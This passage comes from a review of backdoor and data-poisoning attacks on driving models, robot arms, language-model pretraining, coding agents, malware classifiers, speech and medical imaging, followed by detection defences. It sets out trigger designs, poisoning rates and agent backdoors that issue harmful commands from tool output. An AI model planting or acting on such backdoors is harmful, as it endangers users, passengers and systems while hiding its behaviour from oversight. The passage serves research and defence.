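The sample of real photographs is small, with 100 for the balloon and 25 each for the cone and the football. The cone's rates don't correspond to whole numbers out of 25, so the true count may differ. Ni and colleagues collected photographs at varying distances but don't give the breakdown by distance that a safety engineer would need. Some failures came from cluttered scenes, including one full of bicycles.

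On images with no trigger added, the poisoned LLaVA-1.5 recommended the dangerous action 0.3 to 3.7 percent of the time. The rate for the balloon and acceleration was 1.1 percent in the main results but 0.3 percent in a later table. If a car queried the model once a second, a rate of 1.1 percent would produce about 40 false recommendations an hour, which a test drive should reveal. The rate was highest for the cone and braking, perhaps because some nuScenes scenes already contain real cones. Ni and colleagues give no rates for an unpoisoned model, so some of the recommendations to brake suddenly may not have come from the poisoning.

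Two standard question-answering benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor, because the model's scores on them fell by less than half a point. Further fine-tuning on 3,000 clean images from the rear camera reduced the football trigger's success rate to almost zero. Ni and colleagues consider this too much work for companies that rely on other people's models, but a company that adapts a downloaded model to its own cars would do similar work anyway.

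### Reflections, graffiti and a change of language

Attackers who control only the data have had less success with image triggers. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) borrowed a trigger from image classification, the faint reflection a window adds to a photograph. They blended reflections into front-camera images from DriveLM, a set of questions and answers about nuScenes scenes, and added a long irrelevant passage before each correct answer. They aimed to delay the car's decision without making the answer wrong.

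With 10 percent of the training images poisoned, success rates ranged from zero to 46 percent, depending on the model, the reflected object and the added passage. In a further test on one model, poisoning 5 percent of the images gave a success rate below 3 percent, and poisoning 20 percent gave 61 to 71 percent. These figures are rough, because the results table repeats the same numbers for two passages. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on general vision-language models, also found that the poisoning rate strongly affects success. On LLaVA-1.5, image triggers that did poorly at a poisoning rate of 1 percent became reliable at about 5 percent.

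In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words. They did not measure the delay in seconds or connect the model to a car. A system that acts on a short command or cuts off long answers might not respond any more slowly.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined an image trigger with a language trigger in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to paint graffiti on walls in DriveLM scenes and translated the questions from English into Chinese. The model was a small question-answering system with versions of 235 million and 769 million parameters. The next table shows attack success rates for the larger version, with three older image attacks as baselines.

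| Trigger | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | Average false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 30% | 35% | 45% | 0.02% |
| Pattern blended over the image | 50% | 70% | 75% | 0.04% |
| Invisible pattern | 60% | 65% | 70% | 0.02% |
| Graffiti only | 5% | 10% | 20% | 2.05% |
| Chinese only | 95% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Graffiti and Chinese | 75% | 95% | 100% | 0% |

Almost all the effect comes from the change of language. Graffiti alone did worse than the plain patch, and adding it to the Chinese question lowered the average success rate from 95 to 90 percent. A change of language is probably easy to learn because it affects every word of the question and hardly ever occurs in the clean English training data.

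Wang and colleagues argue that the graffiti makes the trigger more specific, so that the backdoor needs both parts. As evidence, they report that the smaller model's false positives averaged 0.19 percent with both parts and 0.36 percent with Chinese alone. That difference appears to come from a single answer, since the smaller model's rates all fit tests of 180 to 195 clean questions. Even zero false positives in a test that size would be compatible with a true rate above 1 percent. A better test would be to ask a model trained on both parts a Chinese question without graffiti, but Wang and colleagues don't report one. If Chinese alone is enough to set off the backdoor, any Chinese-speaking passenger could do so by accident.

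The success rates are also coarse, all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 triggered cases per test. An attacker would also need to control the question, which the developer writes in advance in many driving systems. The graffiti was entirely digital.

### Why steering a robot is harder than spoiling its task

Most attacks on vision-language-action models only try to make the robot fail. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared these attacks with their own, which tries to make the robot carry out a different task from start to finish. They poisoned 4 percent of the demonstrations by adding an object to the images and a phrase to the instruction, and replacing the recorded actions with those for another task. They then trained the models as usual.

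The experiments used three models and LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. An existing attack that aimed only to make the arm fail its task succeeded almost every time. The new attack made the arm complete the attacker's task in 58 percent of trials on average, and in 28 percent on the suite with the longest and most varied tasks. As with the Chinese questions, words were the more reliable trigger. The phrase alone succeeded in 67 percent of trials, more than both triggers together, and the object alone succeeded in 46 percent.

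Failure rates can also overstate how well an attack works. Li and colleagues count any failed task as a success for the attacker, although robots also fail without triggers. On the hardest suite, one of their poisoned models completed only 19 percent of tasks when no trigger was present, so a trigger with no effect would have had a measured success rate of about 81 percent.

Completing the attacker's task is harder because every action changes what the camera sees next. If a model carried out each of five steps correctly 90 percent of the time, it would complete all five only 59 percent of the time. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, measured at which step attacks failed. The arm had to ignore its instruction, pick up the trigger object and place it on a plate. Older attacks almost always made the arm approach the object. One of them often failed between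 lifting the object and releasing it, and another between releasing it and leaving it stable on the plate.

#### What 1 percent poisoning achieved

Huang and colleagues poisoned 1 percent of the demonstrations, which meant five of 500 in one suite. They compared their own method with ordinary training on poisoned data, using OpenVLA, its variant OpenVLA-OFT, and two π-series models. The ordinary-training results below are for Li and colleagues' attack, adapted to this task. All figures are from trials with the trigger present.

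| Model | Clean model fails its task | Ordinary training: robot fails its task | Ordinary training: robot completes attacker's task | Huang and colleagues' training: robot completes attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 32.3% | 93.7% | 10.6% | 75.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.8% | 70.3% | 16.8% | 79.0% |
| π0 | 8.7% | 74.8% | 17.9% | 78.3% |
| π0.5 | 5.9% | 72.3% | 16.6% | 80.3% |

The two middle columns apply to an attacker who can only supply data. Averaged over the four models, five poisoned demonstrations in each suite spoiled the task in 78 percent of trials but steered the whole task in only 15.5 percent. Li and colleagues steered models more successfully, partly because they poisoned more of the data. Their attacker's task also came from the benchmark, so the models had probably learned it from clean demonstrations and only needed to connect it with the trigger.

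The last column requires much more access. Huang and colleagues first used the victim's model to adjust the trigger object's surface, size and position until the model attended to it instead of the object named in the instruction. They then changed how the model learns, which an attacker who can only alter the data can't do. In ordinary training, clean and poisoned examples pushed the parameters in conflicting directions 68 percent of the time, and the clean examples dominated because they far outnumbered the poisoned ones. The new procedure uses each kind of example to update a separate set of added parameters, then merges both sets into the model.

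Huang and colleagues tested the special training procedure and the adjusted trigger separately on OpenVLA-OFT. The special training procedure achieved only 20 percent success with an unadjusted trigger. The adjusted trigger achieved 69 percent when all the examples updated the same parameters, and the two together achieved 86 percent. The design of the trigger therefore mattered more than the special training. This suggests that an attacker who knows the model but can only supply data might do much better than 15.5 percent, but it isn't proof, because Huang and colleagues still ran the training themselves.

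Fine-tuning on clean demonstrations for 5,000 steps lowered this backdoor's success rate only from 86 to 73 percent, whereas clean fine-tuning almost eliminated the BadVLMDriver backdoor.

### Tests on real arms

Several of these attacks were weaker on a real robot than in simulation. Li and colleagues tested an attack that makes the arm open its gripper when a blue cube is in view. On one model, it succeeded about 94 percent of the time in simulation and 20 percent on a real arm. Their own attack steered the real arm through the attacker's task in half the trials, but the poisoned model completed only 60 percent of its ordinary tasks.

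Huang and colleagues trained a π0.5 model for a real arm with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. When the trigger, a blue cup, was in view, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its assigned task in 72. Without the cup, it failed its assigned task in 32 of 80 trials, so the backdoor cannot have caused all 72 failures. The attacker's task succeeded 40 percent of the time in one of the four settings and 70 percent in another. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the attack works in surroundings that were not in the training data.

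*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot arm's starting pose as the trigger instead of a visual cue. The attacker can alter only the training data and doesn't know the victim's model. The attacker poisons 10 of 100 real demonstrations for a task by slightly changing the starting joint angles and reversing every recorded movement. Someone who services the robot could later activate the backdoor by setting the arm to that pose.

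Across five tasks and five models, the real arm failed 90 to 98 percent of the time from the trigger pose. Two earlier attacks with visible triggers made it fail 36 to 76 percent of the time, although they had caused failure 80 to 89 percent of the time on three of the four simulated suites. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the camera image, whereas joint angles don't depend on lighting. But they don't report how often an unpoisoned model fails from the trigger pose. A model that has always started from one position might fail from another even without poisoning, so the 90 to 98 percent may overstate the backdoor's effect.

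Reversing the movements worked better than replacing them with random ones. Random movements lowered both the attack's success and the robot's ordinary performance. BadVLMDriver's false answers also kept most of the original answer and changed only the action. In both cases, the most effective false label was the true label altered by a consistent rule.

### Who supplies the demonstrations and the checkpoints

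The person who records a robot demonstration usually controls both the scene and the actions. They can put a blue cup on the table and pick it up instead of the bowl named in the instruction. The video then matches the recorded movements, and only the instruction is wrong. At the poisoning rate Huang and colleagues used, one person could record all the poisoned demonstrations in a few minutes.

Such small datasets are also quick to inspect. Each of Guo and colleagues' demonstrations lasts 30 seconds, so watching all 100 for a task would take 50 minutes. A viewer would probably notice an arm picking up the wrong object. Reversed movements would be harder to spot because the attacker changes the recorded actions and not the video, but replaying those actions on a robot would reveal the reversal.

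Guo and colleagues expect developers to collect this final dataset where the robot will work, which limits access to employees and contractors. Developers may have trained the underlying general model earlier on a shared collection such as Open X-Embodiment, which combines demonstrations from many kinds of robot. None of these experiments poisoned a collection of that size, where five demonstrations would be a tiny share, or tested whether such a backdoor would survive later fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues also suggest a benign use of the same technique, in which owners of shared data plant a harmless response to a secret pose and later check whether someone had trained a model on their data. In their tests, the correct pose ranked first among the candidates 97 percent of the time.

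An attacker who can alter the finished checkpoint doesn't need to plant demonstrations in the training set. *FlipVLA* (2026) changed 68 bits in a checkpoint of GR00T N1.7, a robot model. With a red mug in view, the model's success rate on simulated tasks fell from 95 to 7.5 percent, while its performance without the mug changed by less than one point. Inspecting the training data could not reveal this backdoor. A developer could detect the change by comparing the file with a trusted copy, unless the original publisher had made it.

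### From an answer or an arm to a moving car

None of the tests on driving models in this group moved a vehicle, even in simulation. They measured the text that a model produced. In the systems that Ni and colleagues describe, a separate planner turns that text into control signals, and it might not accelerate towards a pedestrian even if the model recommends it. The 92 percent success rate for the balloon is therefore good evidence that someone can corrupt a model's recommendations, but weak evidence of how often a car would hit anyone. *BadDreamer* came closer to measuring danger on the road because it followed the error from a world model to a planned path.

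The robot tests are better evidence of physical effects, since the arms really moved and the model had to respond to the results. But the arms worked at a table, with the trigger close to the camera. A car approaches its trigger from far away, and at 50 km/h it covers about 14 metres a second. A backdoor that activates only when the balloon is large in the picture may activate too late for the model's answer to affect what the car does.

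The robot results may understate the danger to cars in one respect. Steering an arm through a complete task chosen by the attacker was difficult with ordinary training, but making the arm fail was easy. A failing arm may drop a toy apple, but a car can crash if the attacker merely makes it brake or swerve at the wrong moment.

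## Text, code, malware, speech and medical images

A language model receives the same characters somebody typed, so a trigger phrase doesn't have to survive distance, glare or a change of angle. Its training data is also unusually open, because anyone who can publish a web page might contribute to it. Developers first train the model on huge collections of web text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they use smaller curated sets to teach it to answer questions and refuse harmful requests.

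### 250 documents

Larger language models normally train on more text, so an attacker who needed to poison a fixed share of the data would have to write more documents for each new generation of models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers do need a fixed share. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

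The behaviour they planted was harmless. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured this by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

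Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token w_t given the tokens before it. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

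This is the best evidence so far that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data. "Near-constant" slightly overstates the result, because an experiment with only three quantities of poisoned documents can't show whether the minimum rises from, say, 120 to 240 as models grow. But models of all sizes learned the backdoor at similar points in training, which makes a large rise unlikely.

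In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 percent of the training examples, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. The model needed more poisoned examples when many appeared in the same batch, the group of examples used for one parameter update. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor.

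The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a chat model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack. However, the added examples were harmless requests, which don't train the model to unlearn the backdoor. The data always contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding many more refusals would weaken the backdoor.

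The study also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Gibberish is also about the easiest behaviour to plant, because any nonsensical output counts.

### From gibberish to a command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor could survive later training on clean data and produce a harder behaviour. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, poisoning up to 0.1 percent of it, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was supposed to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

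One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths would occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker would need to do nothing after the poisoning. The table gives attack success rates after all the clean post-training, with 0.1 percent of the text poisoned.

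| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates are not comparable with those for image classifiers, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 8 percent per attempt would produce the 92.7 percent in the table, since $1-0.92^{32}\approx0.93$. Their measure is reasonable for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day, but it is less informative about any single encounter. The controls were good, with unpoisoned models never issuing the command and poisoned models issuing it in at most 0.06 percent of attempts without the trigger.

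The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. Some imitated a conversation in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. With the largest model and the file-path trigger, the prose documents succeeded 92.7 percent of the time and the imitation conversations 3.2 percent. A developer who filtered out text resembling chat transcripts would therefore miss the more effective documents.

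This attack also needed far more documents than the gibberish one. At 0.1 percent, the poison amounted to about 500,000 short documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents with the rare string, the agent issued the command for 1.4 percent of prompts, compared with 20 percent at the full rate. Both results come from the same series of single runs. 250 documents should therefore not be treated as a general threshold for language models. A harder behaviour that has to survive post-training seems to need many more, although the two studies also differ in their triggers and in how they count success.

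Evidence conflicts on whether larger models retain the effects of poisoning better. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept the backdoor better. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for a different kind of poisoning, which used comments in public discussions to make a model prefer one named thing to another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the shift in preference, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 percent. This attack had no trigger, which may explain the difference. Clean fine-tuning data can alter a general preference through any prompt, but they rarely contain the trigger and so have little direct effect on a backdoor.

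### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model connected to a computer by a program called a harness. It reads and edits files and runs commands with little supervision. An attacker can put a trigger in a file that the agent will read during an ordinary task, so the user doesn't have to type it.

Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can cause coding agents to run malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor in a capable agent, but that other AI agents can find such edits by looking for anomalies in the model's weights.

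*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for an attack through training data. The attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it, and so has full control over the training procedure as well as the data. The researchers used models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and about 2,400 recordings of a larger model solving programming tasks. In the poisoned recordings, the trigger appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools, and the agent then issued a harmful command. One such command deleted the user's work, another leaked later commands to the attacker, and the third opened the machine to remote control.

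For each poisoned recording, the training set also included a matching clean one without the trigger, so that the agent would respond to the trigger and not to the surrounding text. The patch trajectories in the reinforcement-learning attack on driving agents had a similar purpose. The paper gives the poisoning rate as a proportion of the original clean recordings, so it is higher than the poisoned share of the whole training set.

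| Stated poisoning rate | Share of the whole training set | Success on tasks like those in training | Success in unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | above zero in some tests | 0% |
| 25% | 17% | 86 to 100% | 33 to 63% |
| 50% | 25% | 86 to 100% | 84 to 95% |

The trigger was the same in both kinds of test, and only the surrounding task changed. In the middle row, the backdoor worked almost perfectly on familiar tasks but failed about half the time in unfamiliar projects, so an evaluator who tested only familiar tasks would overestimate its reliability. The effect of poisoning also depends heavily on the behaviour being taught. The 10 percent rate in the first row is roughly 240 poisoned recordings, almost the number that made models of all sizes produce gibberish, but it had no effect in unfamiliar projects.

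The backdoor depended on the agent's written reasoning. In the poisoned recordings, the agent wrote that it had found the trigger and then issued the command. When Syros and colleagues removed these notes, the backdoor's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell from 95 to 1 percent for the smaller model and from 84 to 0 percent for the larger. Software that monitors the reasoning might therefore catch this backdoor, but a user who reads only the agent's final reply might see nothing unusual.

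Poisoning made the agents worse at ordinary programming, so the researchers then trained them briefly with reinforcement learning on clean tasks. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the smaller model's score fell from 31.0 to 24.1 percent after poisoning, then rose to 35.6, so a user comparing scores would have had reason to choose the backdoored version over the original. The backdoor was unaffected, with a success rate of 96 percent. The larger model's score fell from 40.9 to 35.8 percent and recovered only to 36.5. The paper's claim that reinforcement learning restores most of the loss holds for this model only when tasks that timed out are excluded.

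A backdoor in a coding agent can also carry over to another harness, the program that presents tools to the model. The agents learned the backdoor from recordings made with Claude Code. In that harness, it succeeded 97 percent of the time with the smaller model and 91 percent with the larger. The rates fell to 74 and 77 percent in a second harness, Pi, and to 37 and 63 percent in a third. The harnesses present tools in similar but not identical formats.

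### Malware classifiers

Antivirus companies train classifiers to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. According to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), they need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files and often get them from shared feeds that anyone can submit programs to. The submitter doesn't choose a file's label, which depends on the verdicts of several existing antivirus engines.

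An attacker in this position has to use clean-label poisoning. They submit harmless programs that carry the trigger, the engines correctly label them as harmless, and the classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless programs. The attacker then adds the trigger to malware. The equivalent approach with sunglasses mostly failed on faces. But harmless software is a far more varied class, with custom programs and many versions of popular ones, so an unusual combination of features may give the classifier useful extra evidence.

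The classifiers in this study don't read a program as a person would. They receive a list of numbers, called features, that describe the file and its metadata. A trigger is a set of chosen values for a few of these features. To choose them, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method for explaining a model's decisions by approximating them with a sum:

$$g(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\phi_j x_j$$

Each x_j is a feature, and φ_j estimates how far the feature pushes the decision towards "malicious" (if positive) or "harmless" (if negative). The attacker can look for features that give the classifier little evidence either way, or for ones that already push strongly towards "harmless". The method works with different kinds of classifier because it needs only their inputs and outputs.

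An attacker who adds a trigger to malware can't set every feature freely, because the program still has to work. Severi and colleagues built a tool that adds a trigger to Windows programs without changing what they do, and used similar methods for Android apps and PDF files. They report high success rates in many of the scenarios they tried, including some with a limited attacker, and found that the attack was difficult to stop completely with the defences they tested.

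Their definition of a successful backdoor includes the comparison with a clean model that several attacks on LiDAR, planning and robot arms lacked. If F is a clean classifier, F_b the backdoored one, X ordinary files and X_b malicious files with the trigger, an ideal attack satisfies three conditions:

$$F_b(X)=F(X),\qquad F(X_b)=y,\qquad F_b(X_b)=y_b\neq y$$

Here y is the correct label and y_b the attacker's. The middle condition requires the clean classifier to recognise the triggered malware.

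Severi and colleagues also reject the assumption in *BadNets* that the attacker trains the model, since security companies usually keep control of training. An outsider can only add files to the feed that supplies training files. One percent of a training set of tens of millions would be at least 100,000 files, but a program can generate and submit files far faster than anyone can photograph road signs. The later *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) develops a selective backdoor, meant to hide only some malware. Such a backdoor would be harder to find, because adding the trigger to other malicious files might not expose it.

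### Speech

In speech recognition, a trigger can be a sound played through a loudspeaker or spoken by a person. Before it reaches the model, the room adds echoes, other sounds mix with it, and the microphone picks up some frequencies better than others. Phone calls and audio compression then discard part of the recording. A trigger edited into an audio file avoids most of these changes, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well the same sound would work when played across a room.

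Recording limits an attacker's use of inaudible triggers. A device that takes 16,000 samples a second can represent only frequencies below 8,000 hertz, half its sampling rate, so it could not record an ultrasonic tone above 20,000 hertz at that pitch. At 44,100 samples a second, the limit is about 22,000 hertz, so the recording could preserve a tone just above the range of human hearing if the microphone picks it up. Compression could still remove the tone, because it is designed to discard what listeners won't miss. An attacker would probably do better to use an ordinary, audible sound and vary its volume and echo across the training examples.

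In speech recognition, the label depends on the task. For a voice-command system, it is one word from a short list, and an attacker replaces it with another, as in image classification. For a transcription system, it is a whole sentence, and a false one must be plausible enough to pass a check against the recording. What an attacker can alter also depends on how the data is collected. In Mozilla's Common Voice project, volunteers record sentences they are given and other volunteers check the results, so a contributor controls the sound but not the text. Someone who sells a company recordings with transcripts controls both the sound and the text.

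### Medical images

Medical images look like the easiest case for carrying over a classification trigger, since many models assign a diagnosis to a whole scan. But the data is harder to get at because hospitals hold the scans and restrict access to protect patients. The likely attackers are therefore employees, contractors or suppliers of a shared dataset. A hospital that takes part in federated learning could also poison its own share of the training data.

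Medical datasets are often small. Five percent of 2,000 scans is only 100 images, but a radiologist could also recheck all 2,000 diagnoses.

The trigger must also work despite differences between scanners and later processing. A CT scan records density on a scale of several thousand values, and software often keeps only the range useful for one kind of tissue and converts it to a few hundred shades of grey. A faint pattern outside that range disappears. Resizing and cropping can remove a mark in the corner. Colour is useless for a physical trigger, as it is with LiDAR, because an X-ray machine records how much radiation passes through an object. A small piece of metal would show up clearly, but staff might remove it before the scan.

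Scanner differences can also produce something like a backdoor without an attacker. If one hospital treats sicker patients and its scanner leaves a distinctive mark on every image, the mark predicts disease in the training data. A model may then rely on the mark, as the traffic-light model relied on billboards. An evaluator who finds such a dependence therefore can't assume someone planted it.

### Access to the data and freedom over the trigger

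| Domain | Who can add training data | Control over the label | What limits the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model pretraining | Anyone whose text a developer collects | Complete, since the text is what the model learns to predict | Filtering and later clean training |
| Coding-agent fine-tuning | Supplier of recordings or of a finished checkpoint | Complete | Unfamiliar projects and harnesses |
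| Malware detection | Anyone who submits files to a shared feed | None | The program must still work |
| Speech recognition | Volunteers or data suppliers, depending on the dataset | Varies, and often none for volunteers | Air, microphones and compression |
| Medical imaging | Hospital staff, contractors and dataset suppliers | Depends on their role | Scanner differences and image processing |

The domains where an attacker can most easily add training data are often not the ones where a trigger is easiest to design. A malware author can submit files to a feed without asking anyone, but must work with correct labels and a small set of harmless changes. Few people can get write access to a hospital's image archive, but those who do can draw almost any pattern that survives processing. Web text is open and gives the attacker great freedom over the trigger, yet the number of documents in the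 experiments still varied several hundredfold or more depending on the behaviour the attacker wanted. With a driving company's own camera logs, it is hard both to get access and to design a trigger that works.

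## Checking a dataset and a model before relying on them

Someone who has both the training data and the model can look for a backdoor in six steps: record where the data came from, compare labels with content, search for rare features that go with odd labels, scan the trained model, test it with likely triggers, and monitor it in use. Someone who buys a finished model has to start with the scan. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* advises combining several safeguards because none is enough alone. It also found that detection methods that work on one type of AI often fail on another, so defences, like attacks, do not always carry over.

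### Recording where the data came from

A provenance record lists who recorded each example, when and with which sensor, who labelled it, and every later change. It should also hold a cryptographic hash of each file, a fingerprint that reveals whether someone swapped a picture after the record began. If the car hashes its own video, the record could also reveal the edited frames in the vanishing-rider attack.

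A matching fingerprint doesn't rule out that a file was poisoned before it was uploaded. A photograph of a staged scene, or one that the contributor edited before uploading it, will still match. Once someone finds a poisoned example, though, they can use the record to find everything else from the same contributor.

### Comparing labels with content

In a label audit, a second annotator, or a model trained on trusted data, judges whether each label fits its content. This can find dirty-label poisoning, but small samples often miss it. If m of N examples are poisoned, a random sample of n examples misses all of them with a probability of roughly

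$$\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{m}$$

The attack with rotated stop signs used about 20 mislabelled pictures in a set of 39,211. An auditor would need to check about 5,500 random pictures for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. In the version with four mislabelled pictures, the auditor would need to check about 20,700 for the same chance, which is more than half the dataset.

Training data for object detectors needs a different kind of audit, in which annotators label a sample of images again without seeing the original boxes. Someone who reviews only the existing boxes will not see that one has been deleted.

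No label audit can detect a clean-label attack, because every label correctly describes its example. When Parsons and Li added a dense ball of points to some of the cars in a LiDAR dataset, "car" was still the right label. The poison is a pattern across examples, so nobody can see it by judging them one at a time. Checking driving actions won't reveal *BadDreamer* either, because its attacker can't change the action labels.

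### Searching for rare features that go with odd labels

The simplest way to search for a trigger is to count how often each feature occurs with each label. For the attack that relabelled people under umbrellas as stop signs, counting overlapping bounding boxes would find well over a thousand stop signs under umbrellas. But this works only for features that somebody has recorded, and few datasets record stickers or mud.

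Two well-known defences avoid this by looking at how a model trained on the suspect data reacts to each example. Activation Clustering records which neurons respond to each training image and sorts the images of each class into groups. If one class splits into two distinct groups, one of them may be poisoned. Spectral Signatures looks for outliers instead. If R(x) is the list of neuron activations for image x, R̄ is the average for its class, and v is the direction in which the class varies most, each image gets the score

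$$s(x)=\big((R(x)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains again.

Both methods assume that a trigger makes the model react unusually. Wenger and colleagues tested them on six of their everyday objects, leaving out the earrings. Activation Clustering did worse than flagging photographs at random. It flagged 41 to 54 percent of the poisoned photographs on average, depending on the object, but also 58 to 74 percent of the clean ones.

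Spectral Signatures found 41 to 45 percent of the poisoned photographs. Removing the flagged photographs and retraining lowered the attack's success by less than 2 percent. The amount of poison left helps to explain this small drop. The attacker had poisoned 25 percent of the data, and about 16 percent was still poisoned after the removal, which is within the range where most of the objects worked as triggers.

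Wenger and colleagues found that Activation Clustering failed because photographs with and without a trigger object activated largely the same neurons, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.86. They suggest that sunglasses and bandanas are already among the features a face model has learned, unlike an edited block of random pixels.

### Scanning the trained model

A defender can scan a finished model for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. The TrojAI programme, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, compared two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models, but is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would set off a backdoor. It needs far more computation, but the TrojAI report calls it arguably the most successful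 approach in the programme's competitions.

Neural Cleanse is the standard example of trigger inversion. For each class y_t, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class:

$$\min_{m,\delta}\;\sum_{x}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta),\,y_t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here δ is the pattern, m is a mask that sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the image, and λ sets the penalty for a large mask. If the mask for one class is far smaller than those for the others, Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor.

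In Wenger and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in 60 percent of the models with coloured dots as the trigger, 30 percent with white tape and 10 percent with sunglasses. It found no backdoors in the models with a bandana or a tattoo. It probably missed the bandana models because a bandana is large and looks different in every photograph, so no small fixed patch can reproduce its effect. *BEAGLE* (2023) notes more generally that an inversion method that works against one kind of attack may fail against another, and the defender doesn't know in advance which kind to expect.

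#### Scanners for object detectors

ODSCAN (2024) and Django (2023) apply trigger inversion to object detectors. According to *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), both require the model's weights and training data, neither of which a buyer of a closed model has.

ODSCAN also narrows its search by assuming a small, solid-coloured trigger that changes one particular class into another. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on 216 backdoored detectors and 72 clean ones. The backdoors affected whole scenes, for example by making every object disappear. ODSCAN classified all 288 models as clean. This was a hard test for a method designed for local triggers, but an evaluator who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect can't tell whether a clean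 result means that the model has no backdoor or that ODSCAN missed it.

Wang and colleagues' own scanner, DistScan, doesn't search for a trigger. It runs the detector on clean images and counts how often each class appears among the candidate boxes, before non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It then compares these shares, P, with the shares of each class in the training labels, Q:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

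The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Poisoning tends to shift the detector's predictions towards or away from certain classes, even when no trigger is present, so a high KL divergence suggests a backdoor.

DistScan classified 97 percent of the models correctly on average, but the conditions were favourable. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on those same models, and kept only backdoors that almost completely ruined the detector's output. In further tests on attacks from BadDet and on two more detector designs, DistScan averaged an AUROC of 0.87 and ODSCAN 0.58. AUROC is the chance that a scanner gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

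DistScan is also sensitive to its settings. It ignores candidate boxes with a confidence below 0.0005, and raising that cut-off to 0.001 reduced its accuracy with Faster R-CNN on COCO from 95 to 68 percent. The defender also needs accurate class counts, which may have to come from the same supplier as the model.

#### Looking by eye

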